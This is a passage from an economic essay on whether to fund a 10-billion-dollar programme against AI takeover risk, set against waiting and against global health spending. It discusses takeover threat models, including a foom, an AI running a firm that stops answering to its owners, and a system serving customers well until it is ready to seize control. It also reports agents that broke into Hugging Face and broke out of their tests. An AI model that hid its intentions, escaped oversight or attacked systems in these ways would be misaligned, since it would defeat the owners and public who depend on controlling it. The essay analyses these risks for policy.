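His broader conclusion can still hold after this correction, but only if the risk is larger or the tools are better. In the survey of AI researchers that he cites, the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Leaving aside how far to trust such answers, at 5% the corrected figure is 1.5 and spending pays again. The same correction turns his rough 1.8% a year into 1.8% of one year's consumption spread over the whole period. That is about 1,000 dollars per American, or 340 billion dollars in total, thirty-four times the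 cost of the programme. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he could not give an exact number but the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The corrected rough figure is consistent with that, if 0.01 is a fair guess at effectiveness.

The 10-billion-dollar programme would cost about 0.03% of a year's GDP. On the baseline curve, it would lower the risk by about 1 in a million, well short of the 3 in a million needed to justify its cost, so a reader who accepts every baseline number should reject it. If the risk is 5%, five times the baseline, and the tools are equally effective, the programme would lower the risk by between 5 and 6 in a million. Its benefits would then be almost twice its cost, so it would be worth funding.

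Another difficulty, Lashkari notes, is that the model treats the probabilities as known. He suggests considering a planner who is unsure which probabilities are right and prepares for the worst of the plausible ones. This planner spends more if the doubt is about the size of the risk, but less if it is about whether the spending works, because the worst plausible case is then that it does not.

### Paying for certainty

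Growiec and Prettner start from a different choice, whether to build AI that can do all economically valuable work. They use "takeover" more broadly than usual, to mean that machines make the world's main decisions, even if they are benevolent and people flourish. In their model, a planner compares a safe world growing at 1.75% a year with an AI-run world that grows much faster but might kill everyone at the start. They ask how large a chance of extinction the planner would accept in return for the faster growth.

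With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, the answer is about 45% if the planner's risk aversion is 1.0, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. (One sentence in the paper misprints the 0.28% figure as 0.0028%.)

Risk aversion in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1.0, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, without limit. Someone whose consumption rises from 100 times the subsistence minimum to 10,000 times becomes twice as well off, which can justify a serious risk of death. At 1.5, satisfaction has a ceiling, and the same person starts at 90% of it and reaches 99% after becoming a hundred times richer, so they have little to gain from taking that risk.

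Growiec and Prettner prefer a value of 1.5, because most estimates from people's behaviour are above 1. They also warn that those estimates describe how individuals spread consumption over time, which may have little to do with how much extinction risk humanity should accept. Experiments on AI systems won't settle this disagreement, which changes the result from 0.28% to 45%, because it is as much about values as about AI.

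Jones found a similar pattern in his earlier work on whether to develop AI. A person with a risk aversion of 1 would accept a 33% chance that AI kills everyone in return for 10% growth. At 2 or 3, the acceptable risk fell to 2% or less. But when he supposed that AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases, even a person with a risk aversion of 3 would accept about 25%, because a ceiling on the value of consumption does not limit the value of extra years of life. If preparation works by slowing AI down, the delay in medical progress would cause more deaths, which are not counted in a safety budget.

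Growiec and Prettner estimate how much a planner would pay for safety if nobody can stop the development of AI. They give the planner a risk aversion of 1.0, the more risk-tolerant setting. Suppose there is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and, if that doesn't happen, a 1% chance of extinction fifty years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to remove both risks, at every combination of growth and discount rates they try. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the figure is 25%. In the United States, 10% of consumption is nearly $2 trillion a year.

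Their verdict that humanity spends far too little on AI safety also depends on how much safety each dollar buys. Their calculation leaves this out, and it is the weakest number in Jones's model. The 10% is the price of guaranteed safety, which nobody is offering. They establish only that the budget could reasonably be very large if effective ways to reduce the risk exist.

### No need for future generations

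People often associate spending on existential risk with longtermism, the view that decisions today should give great weight to the interests of people who may live in the distant future. Extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives, so a longtermist can justify almost any expense to make it slightly less likely. Shulman and Thornley think this argument is unsuitable for a democracy, because a government that followed it would cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and would lose its citizens' support.

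*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* argues that standard cost-benefit analysis supports spending to prevent catastrophes, even if only people now alive count. American agencies have had to apply this method to major regulations since the Reagan administration. As an example, the paper allows $400 billion for a ten-year package against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It assumes the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

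Shulman and Thornley deliberately value the benefits conservatively. They count only American lives, at 7 million dollars each, the bottom of the official range. They discount the benefit at 7% a year as if it all came at the end of the decade, and count the whole cost at the start. The package is still worth 646 billion dollars, of which about 517 billion goes to Americans already alive. With the official central value of a life, a 3% discount rate and the half-point reduction they think more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

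AI safety and governance account for up to 10 billion dollars of the package, the same sum as the programme considered here. Most of the rest goes to defences against pandemics. Shulman and Thornley do not say how much of the 0.1-point reduction in risk comes from the AI spending. On their cautious valuation, that spending pays for itself if it provides 1.5% of the reduction, or 15 in a million. This seems a modest requirement, given that they attribute a large share of the danger to AI.

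The 0.1 points, however, is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds like this one, differing wherever people are uncertain, and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. Their assumption implies an average risk reduction of 25 in a million for each 10 billion dollars in the package, while Jones's baseline curve gives about 1 in a million. The two assumptions differ by a factor of more than twenty, even though Shulman, Thornley and Jones all favour more spending. Evidence about what safety spending has achieved so far would help more than further work on the value of life.

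The early money may do better than Jones's curve implies. Shulman and Thornley estimated that less than 100 million dollars a year was being spent on catastrophic AI risk when they wrote, so the best projects may still lack funding. They also expect returns to fall steeply, because safety measures partly duplicate each other. If one measure halves the chance that a dangerous pathogen spreads, a second measure that would halve the harm from an outbreak has only half as much risk left to remove. This suggests that the first 10 billion dollars would reduce risk more than the same amount spent later.

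### What the spending would be

Everyone could see what the money spent on Covid was for, but Lashkari thinks the nature of the investment is less clear with AI. He also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, as Jones's model requires, because most proposals for reducing the risk would affect that pace. In *i think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans considers a drastic slowdown the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, but thinks it will not happen because AI is too valuable.

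If Gans is right, a research budget achieves nothing, and safety requires people to go without some AI. Li Gan (2026) tries to measure that loss in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models a company that divides its computing power among building stronger AI, safety research and serving customers. Safety research can take computing power from customers, who then get less service now, or from development, which delays better models.

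In the baseline, customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. In return, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Gan describes these figures as a scenario built from judgments about risk, so they are not evidence that safety research works that well. But the example shows how customers could lose a lot under a safety policy that costs the Treasury almost nothing. If part of the 10-billion-dollar programme went towards slowing AI down, a fair account of the programme would include such losses.

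### The asteroid comparison

In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger but questions valuing each life at 10 million dollars. Agencies normally use that figure for dangers such as car and plane crashes, which do not threaten everyone at once. Applying it to extinction assumes that the loss of everyone equals the sum of the individual losses. Also, people who pay for car safety or stay at home in a pandemic get much of the benefit themselves, whereas a country that prevented a takeover would protect the whole world at its own expense.

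She therefore looks at what the United States spends on defence against asteroids, a danger that resembles AI in both respects. A large asteroid could end civilisation, and a country that deflects one protects everybody. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but at first gave it little money to do so. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, and in 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft changed the path of a harmless asteroid.

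Chevalier estimates that, without these efforts, the yearly chance of an asteroid devastating all or a substantial part of the United States would be about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that the programme has halved it. Over ten years, that lowers the risk to each of 340 million Americans by 12 in a million, which saves about 4,080 lives on average. At a generous estimate, the programme has cost the country 3 billion dollars, or about 0.75 million per life. The comparable figure in Jones's model is 7.5 million, because someone who is 40 today will have fewer years left to lose when the danger arrives.

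At 0.75 million dollars per life, the 10-billion-dollar programme has to lower the risk by about 4 in 100,000 to break even.

| Valuation | Break-even reduction | Share of a 1% risk | Share of a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million dollars per American | 3 in a million | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 7.5 million dollars (Jones, danger ten years away) | 4 in a million | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions | 15 in a million | 0.15% | 1.5% |
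| 0.75 million dollars (Chevalier's asteroid figure) | 40 in a million | 0.4% | 4% |

Even on the lowest valuation, a 10 billion dollar programme would be worth its cost if it removed 0.4% of a 1% risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would need the programme to remove 4% of that risk, which is a lot to expect for the money.

The asteroid figure is rough. About two-fifths of the risk it counts comes from "city-killer" asteroids, and the calculation treats a hit by one of these as if it would kill every American. Counting only asteroids large enough to threaten civilisation raises the cost to about 1.2 million dollars per life. But Chevalier assumes that the reduction in risk is permanent, and counting more than ten years of benefit would lower the cost again.

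A more basic problem is that people may have been willing to pay more than they did. A family that buys a cheap smoke alarm does not necessarily place a low value on its members' lives. Asteroid defence may likewise have been a bargain, with little extra protection available for a bit more money. Chevalier deals with this by assuming constant returns, so that twice the money would have bought twice the protection, and she acknowledges that diminishing returns would raise the implied value of a life.

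So the comparison does not show that Jones has overvalued American lives. His figure comes from the money people accept for taking risks themselves, while Chevalier's comes from what Congress chose to spend on their behalf. The public seems to want more spending than Congress's early neglect suggests. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, 60% of American adults made asteroid defence a top priority for NASA and only 9% opposed it. She allows that people may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths, but the survey better fits her other explanation, that the public cannot easily judge whether a government is spending enough against an unlikely disaster. On this evidence, governments probably do underspend on such dangers.

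That suggests the cost-benefit argument may not be enough to persuade a legislature. When Chevalier wrote in September 2025, Congress and the President had maintained spending on planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk. But asteroids may be an unusually discouraging precedent. Lashkari puts American spending on preventing climate change at roughly 0.6 to 1.2%, apparently of GDP, close to the 1% that Jones recommends for AI. Climate change is also a global danger whose prevention helps foreigners as much as Americans, although its trends are more predictable and people can already see some of the damage.

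### Sharing the bill

A safer world benefits even countries that paid nothing for it, so each country has a reason to let the others pay. Chevalier finds that Europe spends about half as much per person on asteroid defence as the United States, which is consistent with European studies' lower estimates of the value of a life. Other countries spend almost nothing.

The temptation to free-ride is strongest for small countries. Suppose a country of 10 million people values each life at 5 million dollars. If it paid for the whole 10 billion dollar programme alone, it would need a risk reduction of 2 in 10,000 to break even, nearly seventy times what the United States needs. Its government could sensibly refuse even if the programme was excellent value for the world. The United States is large enough for the benefit to its own citizens to justify the full cost if the programme works, so free-riding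 by others is no reason for it to refuse.

Agreement between countries matters more as the sums grow. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious valuation, it is worth $646 billion to the United States, so the country should not pay for it alone, but a group of countries that split the cost would all gain.

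A government acting alone has a stronger case for paying for research that other countries can copy than for slowing its own AI development. If American researchers find a way to keep AI systems under control and publish it, foreign companies can use it for free. That is free-riding, but it makes Americans safer too, because a takeover that began abroad would not stop at the border. By contrast, Chevalier points out that if the United States restrained its own AI development, countries with more to gain from quick growth might respond by taking greater risks, which would undo some of the benefit.

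## The case for waiting until the danger is clearer

The cost-benefit calculations compare spending $10 billion on preparation with spending it on consumption. A government could also invest the money and pay for the preparation later, when people know more about the danger. Robin Hanson has argued for waiting, in one form or another, since his debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. He expects AI to become a large part of the world and eventually to deserve a good deal of effort, but thinks most work done far in advance is wasted.

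### Keeping powerful organisations in check

Hanson starts with organisations such as firms, armies and governments. They are more powerful than any individual and, in his view, smarter, yet people keep them mostly under control without approving their every action or understanding their inner workings. In 2017 he credited this to law, competition, social norms and politics. People can sue an organisation that harms them, stop dealing with it, shame it, or shut it out of political coalitions. He admits that these methods sometimes fail and that there have been wars and revolutions, but no organisation has yet destroyed the world.

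In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson (2022) expects owners to do much of the controlling of AI, because they lose first when it goes wrong. If a taxi firm used AI to schedule its cars and they stopped arriving where passengers were waiting, the firm would soon notice and replace the system. A harder case is an AI system that runs the whole firm and stops answering to its investors. Hanson compares this to a coup, which human managers can already stage, and says the loss falls mainly on the owners. Outsiders have more to fear from a runaway car or a nuclear accident, but they have much less to fear if the owner has enough liability insurance to pay for the damage.

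Hanson extends the argument to armies, where it is less convincing. If the generals of a nuclear power seize control, people in other countries have good reason to be afraid, and no insurer could cover their losses.

### What people can learn in advance

In 2019, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed Robin Hanson (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). He asked the interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thinks it would have been absurd for people then to found a research field to do this, and that people should build up a field just before they need it.

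Engineers prepare for accidents that have never happened by studying a specific design. The designers of a nuclear plant can work out what would happen if any part, or any pair of parts, broke, and then change the plans. Hanson doubts that anyone can do this for a system that exists only as an abstract description.

He would therefore leave most of the work until there are real systems that go wrong in specific ways. He told AI Impacts that a hundred people are probably enough to think in general terms about what might go wrong, and that ten might be. He thought someone should also track progress, so that the rest of the world knows when to start. He suggested following how automated American jobs are, using ratings of about 800 occupations. The pattern in those ratings had changed little over twenty years. He conceded that this would measure the ordinary effects of automation and not the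 extreme possibilities, so it would be a poor alarm for a takeover.

Hanson also worries about false alarms. Enthusiasts have been announcing the age of space colonisation for fifty years, and people have learned to ignore them. If the public hears too early that AI is about to become dangerous, it may not listen when the danger is real. This is a better argument against publicity than against research, which a government can fund without alarming the public.

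### Hanson's exception

Hanson accepts that people would have to prepare early for a foom. In the version he described in 2017, a team and its AI system, both tiny on a global scale, find a large improvement in the system's design. The improved system helps them find several more, while everyone else, including other AI teams, improves much less. Within hours to months, the team and its system are more effective than the rest of the world combined at one or more key tasks, such as innovation, or stealing resources while preventing others from stealing them back.

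This condition is demanding because one small team has to get ahead of everyone else combined. Machines could soon become far smarter than people and make the world economy grow much faster without that happening. If it did happen, law, competition, norms and politics might not restrain the system, and safety would depend on how its makers had designed it at the start.

In 2023 Hanson put the chance of such a scenario at much less than 1%. The scenario needs an advance that is unusually large, improves abilities of almost every kind, and stays secret within one project for a long time. He considers each of these rare and the combination even rarer. In the AI Impacts interview he points out that the most-cited papers in every academic field receive only a small share of all citations, and that locomotives improved mostly in small steps. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players,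 looked like a jump when people plotted progress against time, but not against computing power. Thorstad also doubts the growth that a foom would require. Hanson says he would reconsider if a better architecture made a system ten or a hundred times better than its rivals instead of 10% better.

His evidence shows that large jumps are uncommon, but one could still happen. The three rare features might also occur together, since a method that greatly improved an AI system's general ability would produce a gain that was both large and broad. The main obstacle would then be keeping the method secret, which would be hard if rival companies were close behind.

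The size of the steps also determines whether a distant forecast is reassuring. Suppose human-level AI is two centuries away on average. If it could arrive in a single jump in any year, it has a 1 in 200 chance of arriving next year, which Hanson agrees might be high enough to justify doing something now. If it needs a great many small steps, it might come 10% earlier or later than expected but will not come next year. In 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

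### Interest, better tools and the chance of no warning

Suppose the government invests the 10 billion dollars at 5% a year. After ten years it has 16.3 billion. If each research dollar by then achieves three times as much, because researchers have better tools and real systems to study, the fund can buy as much as 48.9 billion dollars would buy today. But the saved money achieves nothing if a takeover comes without a usable warning, one early and clear enough for the government to spend the money in time. If q is the chance of getting no such warning, waiting is better when

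(1 − q) × 1.63 × 3 > 1

Waiting is the better choice as long as q is below about 80%. This result depends much more on research becoming more productive than on interest. If research became no more productive, the threshold would fall to 39%.

The rule tells a government to save everything when q is 79% and spend everything when it is 81%. It is so abrupt because it treats the last dollar as equally useful as the first. Suppose instead that four times the money achieves only twice as much, so that benefits rise with the square root of spending. The best plan is then usually to spend some money now and some later. If x is the sum spent now, in billions, and later money can fully replace early work, the expected benefit is

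q√x + (1 − q)√(x + 4.89(10 − x))

If early and late work are different jobs, each useful on its own, the expected benefit is

√x + (1 − q)√(4.89(10 − x))

Choosing x to make each expression as large as possible gives these sums:

| Chance of no usable warning | Best sum to spend now if later money can replace early work | Best sum to spend now if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Nothing | 1.7 billion dollars |
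| 20% | 0.2 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 50% | 2.6 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 80% | All 10 billion | 8.4 billion |

Hanson's hundred people would cost 500 million dollars over ten years, assuming 500,000 dollars each a year. That is more than the recommended spending in the middle column for a 20% chance of no warning, so his advice already includes a fair amount of insurance. But if money spent late cannot replace early work, someone who accepts the same 20% chance should spend almost five times as much as he suggests.

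### Can late money replace early work?

Hanson responded in the comments to *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* (Dai, 2019), which was a reply to him. He thought that solving a problem usually depends on the total resources people devote to it, not on how long they take, and that AI control did not look like an exception. Other readers disagreed. One pointed out that a thousand times the resources had not made scientific fields progress a thousand times as fast. Another wrote that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein, and that fifty Einsteins would not have found general relativity fifty times as fast.

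A third reader guessed that a software project's output is proportional to its duration times the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a thousand programmers produce three times as much as ten do in the same period, so the ten could match them by working three times as long. But someone else replied that independent teams can work on the same problem. If the solution needs a single breakthrough that a small team can make, as public-key encryption did, each extra team adds another chance of finding it.

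AI safety probably includes both work that has to be done in order and work that many teams can do at once, though nobody knows for sure. That favours funding the first kind modestly over many years and saving more of the money for the second. Spending 100 million dollars a year on the first kind for ten years would use only a tenth of the programme's money.

Wei Dai, who wrote the post, had another objection to saving. He expected that once the warning signs were clear, funding would be plentiful but good researchers would still be scarce, so the saved money would achieve little. Researchers' labor can't be saved either, since doing other work today does not add a safety researcher tomorrow.

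This could matter more than the interest rate. Under the same square-root assumption, if later money can replace early work and the government must either spend everything now or save it all, waiting is better unless the chance of no usable warning exceeds 55%. The threshold falls to 21% if almost nobody else is spending now and other funders would bring ten times as much money once the warning came. Hanson replied to Dai that people in every research area call for more money for their own area, so outsiders should demand a higher standard of evidence. That is a sensible rule for a funder, but it gives no reason to expect that money saved for an emergency would still be scarce when the emergency came.

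### Slow change can also close off the choice

Dai gave four reasons for urgency that do not require a foom:

- Property rights may not survive if AI systems become far more capable than people.
- Aligned systems may cost more to design and run, so unaligned ones could get a head start that the others never make up.
- AI systems' share of the economy may grow slowly by their standards but quickly by human ones.
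- Superintelligent systems could change what people believe and value, even if the law still protected people's property.

One reader replied that developers already have to build adequate control into AI systems, because a completely uncontrollable system is no use to anyone. The reader distinguished this from fully aligning a system's values, which is probably much harder. The reply deals fairly well with a system that obviously malfunctions. It answers the second reason less well, because a company might sell a system that was controllable enough to make money but not to be safe once systems like it ran most of the economy.

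Dai also cited Paul Christiano, who did not think a foom highly likely but still considered alignment work urgent, because the problem might take a long time to solve and AI might arrive quite soon. Christiano had put the chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years at 15%, and within twenty years at 35%. Hanson called those "crazy extreme predictions" and said he would happily bet against them. The two men disagreed about when AI would arrive as well as how suddenly, and waiting is much easier to defend if Hanson was right about the timing.

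Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, has since become more worried. In November 2026 he put the chance of a takeover at 10% within a year, and near 50% within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps, according to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*. Under the simple rule, someone who accepted the three-year estimate and expected no usable warning should wait three years to spend the money only if each research dollar would then achieve at least 1.7 times as much as it does today.

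A gradual change might also weaken the restraints that Hanson relies on. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. If a state got most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, it would have less reason to look after its citizens. Companies that replaced people with AI could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which would make further replacement easier. The loss of human influence could become irreversible even if no AI system plotted against anyone and people could see what was happening the whole time.

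This argument rests on incentives rather than measurements. Governments with oil revenues can depend little on their citizens' labour, yet they differ widely in how they treat them. Still, "wait for a warning" is incomplete advice, because by the time the warning was clear, the voters and courts expected to act on it might have lost much of their power.

Hanson is less troubled by such an outcome than most of his critics. He wrote in 2017 that each generation slowly loses control of the world to the next, and he thought that preventing this would be very hard and not obviously worthwhile. He describes a different worry in The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*, an undated podcast interview: humanity is losing its capacity to adapt, and the present world order is likely to collapse and give way to a more adaptive successor. Someone who shares that view will want to spend at least part of the 10 billion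 dollars on other problems.

### Would the owners notice?

In a 2023 restatement of his position, Hanson extrapolated from earlier changes in the rate of economic growth. He predicted that the transition to an economy dominated by AI would last roughly a decade, which he thought was plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal alignment problems. Liron Shapira objects to this method in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023). He argues that anyone predicting whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would cause human extinction would work out the bomb's effects, not extrapolate from the pace of past economic transitions. He thinks people should reason about superintelligence the same way, and he expects it to be far more capable than any organisation people have managed to control.

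Hanson answered that Shapira kept invoking a single dominant AI system, which would exist only after a foom. Its great intelligence therefore could not explain why its owners had failed to notice and control its early growth. This is a good reply, because Hanson's critics need to explain how the system would escape control while it was still weak.

A commenter wrote that developers had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities and no automatic way to stop training if one appeared. A company that did stop would have to choose between resuming and losing its lead. Hanson replied that businesses watch their revenue closely and would soon investigate if customers began leaving. But customers leave because of bad service, and a system that intended to take over would have a strong reason to serve them well until it was ready. Owners do want control of their systems, but they lack a reliable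 way of knowing whether they have it. Money can help them develop one before the danger is acute.

### Now that there are systems to study

Hanson wanted to wait for real systems, and in 2022 he wrote that none of them seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup. AI agents have since attacked another company's computers. That was far short of a coup, but it is the kind of specific failure he said researchers would need. He also told AI Impacts that it was fine to work on concrete problems as they appeared, such as hackers and deepfakes. By his own standard, researchers should now work on the problem of agents breaking out of their tests.

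Today's agents may also be at a convenient stage for research. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that they are very capable but unreliable, and that this gap protects people from a sudden takeover for now. Skorburg doesn't expect the gap to last, but until it closes, researchers can study systems that do surprising and harmful things but probably cannot carry out a long plan to seize power.

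Part of the assumed threefold gain in productivity came from having real systems to study. Researchers now have them, so further delay would not bring that part of the gain. A government that waited two more years would earn about 10% in interest. If research became no more productive in that time, waiting would be worse than spending now whenever the chance of no usable warning exceeded 9%. If AI tools doubled what each research dollar achieved, the threshold would rise to 55%. The case for delaying now rests mostly on the hope that AI will make safety research much cheaper, and it applies only to the work that AI can speed up.

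Waiting is a poor choice for problems that arise early or that people have only a short time to influence, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recognises. Securing AI companies' computers is probably one of these problems. But detailed research on how to align a design that nobody has built can wait, as Hanson says.

Some people still defend waiting on grounds close to his. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species. They reject fast takeoff and see little use in planning beyond the stage they describe, because people will be better able to prepare for the next stage once they reach this one. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this view, including the idea that people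 shouldn't prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. The economist Roger Myerson, who does not assume a sudden takeover, also wants people to think ahead. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he warns that they might otherwise discover AI's potential for harm too late to avert it, though he regards all current predictions as informed speculation.

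### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Law, the first of Hanson's restraints, has begun to operate. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) gives the investigators' estimate that about 700 agents took part. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

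The suit gives Hanson some support. A developer that loses control of its agents may be sued, which gives every other developer a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. But California sued four months after the break-in, and a takeoff lasting weeks would have been over by then. The agents also attacked a company other than the one running them, so outsiders have more reason to worry about other people's AI systems than Hanson allowed.

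Legislators could use his own remedy to make the law act earlier, by requiring developers to carry liability insurance before they run powerful agents. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect safeguards and charge careless companies more. This would cost the government very little and could work well for break-ins. It would do much less to prevent a takeover, because insurers would not expect anyone to be left to make a claim.

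## The case for spending the money on other problems

People who want to wait still expect to spend the 10 billion dollars on AI eventually. Others would spend it on something else, for reasons that are easy to confuse. Some think the money would save more lives elsewhere, especially if it went to fighting malaria and other diseases of poor countries. Some think that fear of a takeover draws attention away from the harm AI already does. Others would rather make society more resilient in general, because that protects people from pandemics and cyberattacks as well as from a takeover. These claims need separate evidence, since malaria nets could be the better buy even if talk of a takeover distracts nobody.

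### Lives saved per dollar

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2026) directed 427 million dollars to programmes in 32 countries in its 2025 budget year and estimates that they will save 86,000 lives, at about 5,000 dollars per life. The true cost is probably a little lower, because the 427 million includes grants that were not mainly meant to prevent deaths, and the estimate of lives saved leaves those grants out. GiveWell's guide to its estimates (2021, updated November 2025) gives average costs per life saved of 3,500 dollars for vitamin A supplements, 4,000 for malaria medicine, 4,500 for payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, and 5,500 for malaria nets.

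Researchers can test health programmes in randomised trials, but no such trial is possible for preventing a takeover. In one large trial, giving children the antibiotic azithromycin cut child mortality by about 14%. Nobody can identify the particular children whom these programmes saved, and GiveWell warns that its estimates are often highly uncertain. A net costs about 6 dollars to deliver, so at 5,500 dollars per life it takes roughly 900 nets to prevent one death.

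At a cost of 5,000 dollars per life, 10 billion dollars saves 2 million lives. With about 8.3 billion people in the world, the takeover programme would have to lower the chance of human extinction by 2.4 in 10,000 (2 million divided by 8.3 billion) to save as many lives on average. That is 2.4% of the risk if the chance of extinction is 1%, and almost a quarter of the risk if the chance is 0.1%.

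This threshold is about 80 times as high as the 3 in a million at which the programme is worth its cost when only American lives are counted. The American calculation values a life at $10 million, which is 2,000 times the $5,000 that GiveWell estimates it costs to save one. The global comparison also counts 24 times as many people, which reduces the difference to a factor of about 80. GiveWell's figure is so much lower because it is the cost of protecting children whose parents have very little money.

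All the effectiveness estimates in the cost-benefit case fall well short of the higher bar. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of 25 in a million is about a tenth of what is needed, and Jones's are lower still. On these assumptions, global health is the better use of the money by a factor of at least ten, provided that all lives count equally and only people now alive count.

A much larger risk would reverse the result. If Christiano is right to put the chance of a takeover near 50% within three years, and a takeover means extinction, the programme would have to remove only about a two-thousandth of the risk to match malaria nets.

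### Philanthropists and governments

In an interview recorded in October 2025, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, Thorstad said effective altruists had moved hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions, from global health work that saves lives at 5,000 dollars each to high salaries in Silicon Valley and Oxford. He also thinks it matters who gets the money, because cash sent to poor countries spreads wealth while a grant to a Californian research laboratory concentrates it.

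The podcast's host, Jacob Haimes, estimated that funders spent about 180 million dollars on AI safety in 2024. Open Philanthropy supplied about 136 million of it and gave just over twice as much to global health and wellbeing. So even if every dollar spent on AI safety would otherwise have gone to malaria nets, less money shifted that year than Thorstad suggested. Those nets would still have saved about 36,000 lives, which is a serious objection to the spending if the AI work achieved nothing.

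Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since greatly increased its giving to health. Its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced more than five times the 175 million dollars it had first promised for the year. On 30 November it added 3.5 billion dollars for 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) reports that some of the gains from the funder's AI and biosecurity investments will go to malaria nets. Coefficient Giving is expanding its AI work at the same time. Because its total funds are growing, this does not prove that the two causes never compete, but it does show that a funder can believe AI is dangerous without giving less to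 health.

People with very different forecasts about AI can agree that aid is worth most today. Coefficient Giving cites AI progress as a secondary reason to spend on health sooner. If people handle the transition safely, it expects AI to make the world so much richer that poor countries will need less aid later. Thorstad doubts that the transition is near, but he also favours spending on health now. He argues that if dangerous AI is far off, later generations will know more about it, have more money to deal with it, and have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

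The comparison matters more for a foundation than for a government. A foundation that values a child in Nigeria as much as one in Ohio, and could fund either cause, has to explain why it chose the one that saves fewer lives. If Congress rejected the takeover programme, it would be very unlikely to give the 10 billion dollars to GiveWell. The money would go to roads, defence or tax cuts, and the programme might well do more good than those. On these numbers, Premise 6, that nothing else does more good per dollar, is probably false if it covers everything money can buy, but it could be true of the options a legislature is considering.

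### How much money global health can use

Ten billion dollars is more than twenty times what GiveWell directed in 2025. The cheapest opportunities get funded first, so later donations save fewer lives per dollar. GiveWell illustrates this with two hypothetical mosquito net distributions in Nigeria. Spending 1 million dollars where malaria is worst saves 200 lives, at 5,000 dollars each. Spending another 2 million dollars where malaria is less common saves 250 lives, at 8,000 dollars each.

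The price of doing good has already begun to rise. GiveWell used to require a grant to do at least eight times as much good as its benchmark. In 2026 it lowered the requirement to six times, so the weakest grant it will accept does three-quarters as much good per dollar as before. Coefficient Giving halved its standard and will now fund health work that saves a year of healthy life for $100.

Even at that price, the comparison hardly changes. Ten billion dollars would buy 100 million years of healthy life. If the average person now alive has about 40 healthy years left, extinction would destroy roughly 330 billion healthy years, and the programme would have to lower the probability of extinction by 3 in 10,000 to save as many. This is slightly above the earlier threshold, partly because health programmes mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

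Health programmes also seem able to use the money if it arrives over several years. In *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs*, GiveWell expects to make more than 1 billion dollars of grants in 2026, and more than 1 billion outside malaria in 2027. It also aims to make at least 2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 to 2032. Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) estimates that the charity alone could use 4 to 5 billion dollars of new funding over six years. Charities asking for money have a reason to be optimistic about how much they can use, and Coefficient Giving notes that its grantees need time to hire staff and enter new regions. Still, spending 1 billion dollars a year for a decade looks feasible.

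Shulman and Thornley's 25 in a million would match global health only if the cost of saving a life rose tenfold, to about 50,000 dollars. That seems unlikely at this scale. More than 4 million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from preventable causes, and Reid expects GiveWell to keep finding good opportunities faster than it raises money.

### Counting people not yet born

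If future lives also count, a much smaller reduction in risk would justify the spending. About 130 million babies are born each year, so four more centuries at that rate would add 52 billion people. If they count as much as people alive today, the required reduction falls from 240 in a million to 33 in a million.

| Whose lives count | Cost of saving a life elsewhere | Reduction in extinction risk needed | Share of a 1% risk |
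|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 5,000 dollars | 240 in a million | 2.4% |
| People now alive | 10,000 dollars | 120 in a million | 1.2% |
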